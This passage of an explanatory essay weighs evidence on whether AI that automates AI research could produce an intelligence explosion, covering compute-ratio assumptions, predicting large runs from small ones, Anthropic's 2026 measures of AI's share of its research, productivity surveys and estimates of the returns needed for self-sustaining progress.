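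The two models lead to opposite conclusions, and only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, are available to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio stayed the same. If it changed over the decade, the error could distort the estimates from both models, especially the second.

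A better way of learning from small experiments might settle the question in favor of an intelligence explosion. If researchers could predict a large model's behavior from runs a thousandth of its size, they could run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size run takes. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that some predictions from very small runs already work, though other small runs may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. They conclude that the evidence is mixed and that laboratories would have to release more data to resolve the question.

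The ability to predict the results of large experiments from small ones would help a fast takeoff only if it kept improving as AI improved, because a fixed advantage does not remove the limit on progress. This ability is also a kind of prior knowledge. Researchers learned which small experiments to trust by comparing them with large ones, and an AI that started with no built-in knowledge would have to run those large experiments itself.

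### Measurements from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much AI research its own models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale it uses, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, a model completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. The share of the company's AI research at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the work had reached AL5.

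These figures show who does the work, but they don't measure how much faster it gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps people with much of the rest, or lower, because people have to supervise it. Anthropic also made this assessment itself, using internal messages and documents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which should make such figures easier to check.

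Estimates of the speed-up vary. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of technical workers by the research organization METR, in which people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and producing more code or more experiments doesn't mean AI models improve proportionally faster.

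People still choose most of the goals. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models propose a next step for each. Another model, which was shown how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's proposal above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from the previous November. The comparison favors the models because it includes only moments when a researcher chose badly, but the rise suggests that models are getting better at choosing next steps.

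Whether such gains could sustain themselves depends on how much better models speed up research and how much that research improves models. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would sustain itself if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. This threshold rests on an estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to a model's score, so those seven points must make research about three times as productive. At the 9% per point estimated for recent models, they make it less than twice as productive.

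This result depends heavily on how much progress each increase in research effort brings. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, which gives a return of about 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. Using those estimates in the same calculation would lower the threshold from 15% to between 8% and 13%, a range that includes the 9% already observed. But effort may now be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If progress has not sped up to match, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

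Chan and colleagues also estimated that once AI does all the research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress. That acceleration would take longer than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had in mind. Long training runs might slow it further, though developers can improve an existing model in stages without retraining it from scratch.

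Every system behind these numbers learned from human text before it helped with any research, so the numbers measure how fast an AI with prior knowledge can improve. An AI that started without that knowledge would have to acquire it first, and would face the same shortages of computing power and the same long training runs. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Like Lee's physics student, pretrained systems will then have to learn more from their own attempts. A computer can often check those attempts quickly in AI research and mathematics, but many of the answers in biology will still have to come from slow and expensive experiments.
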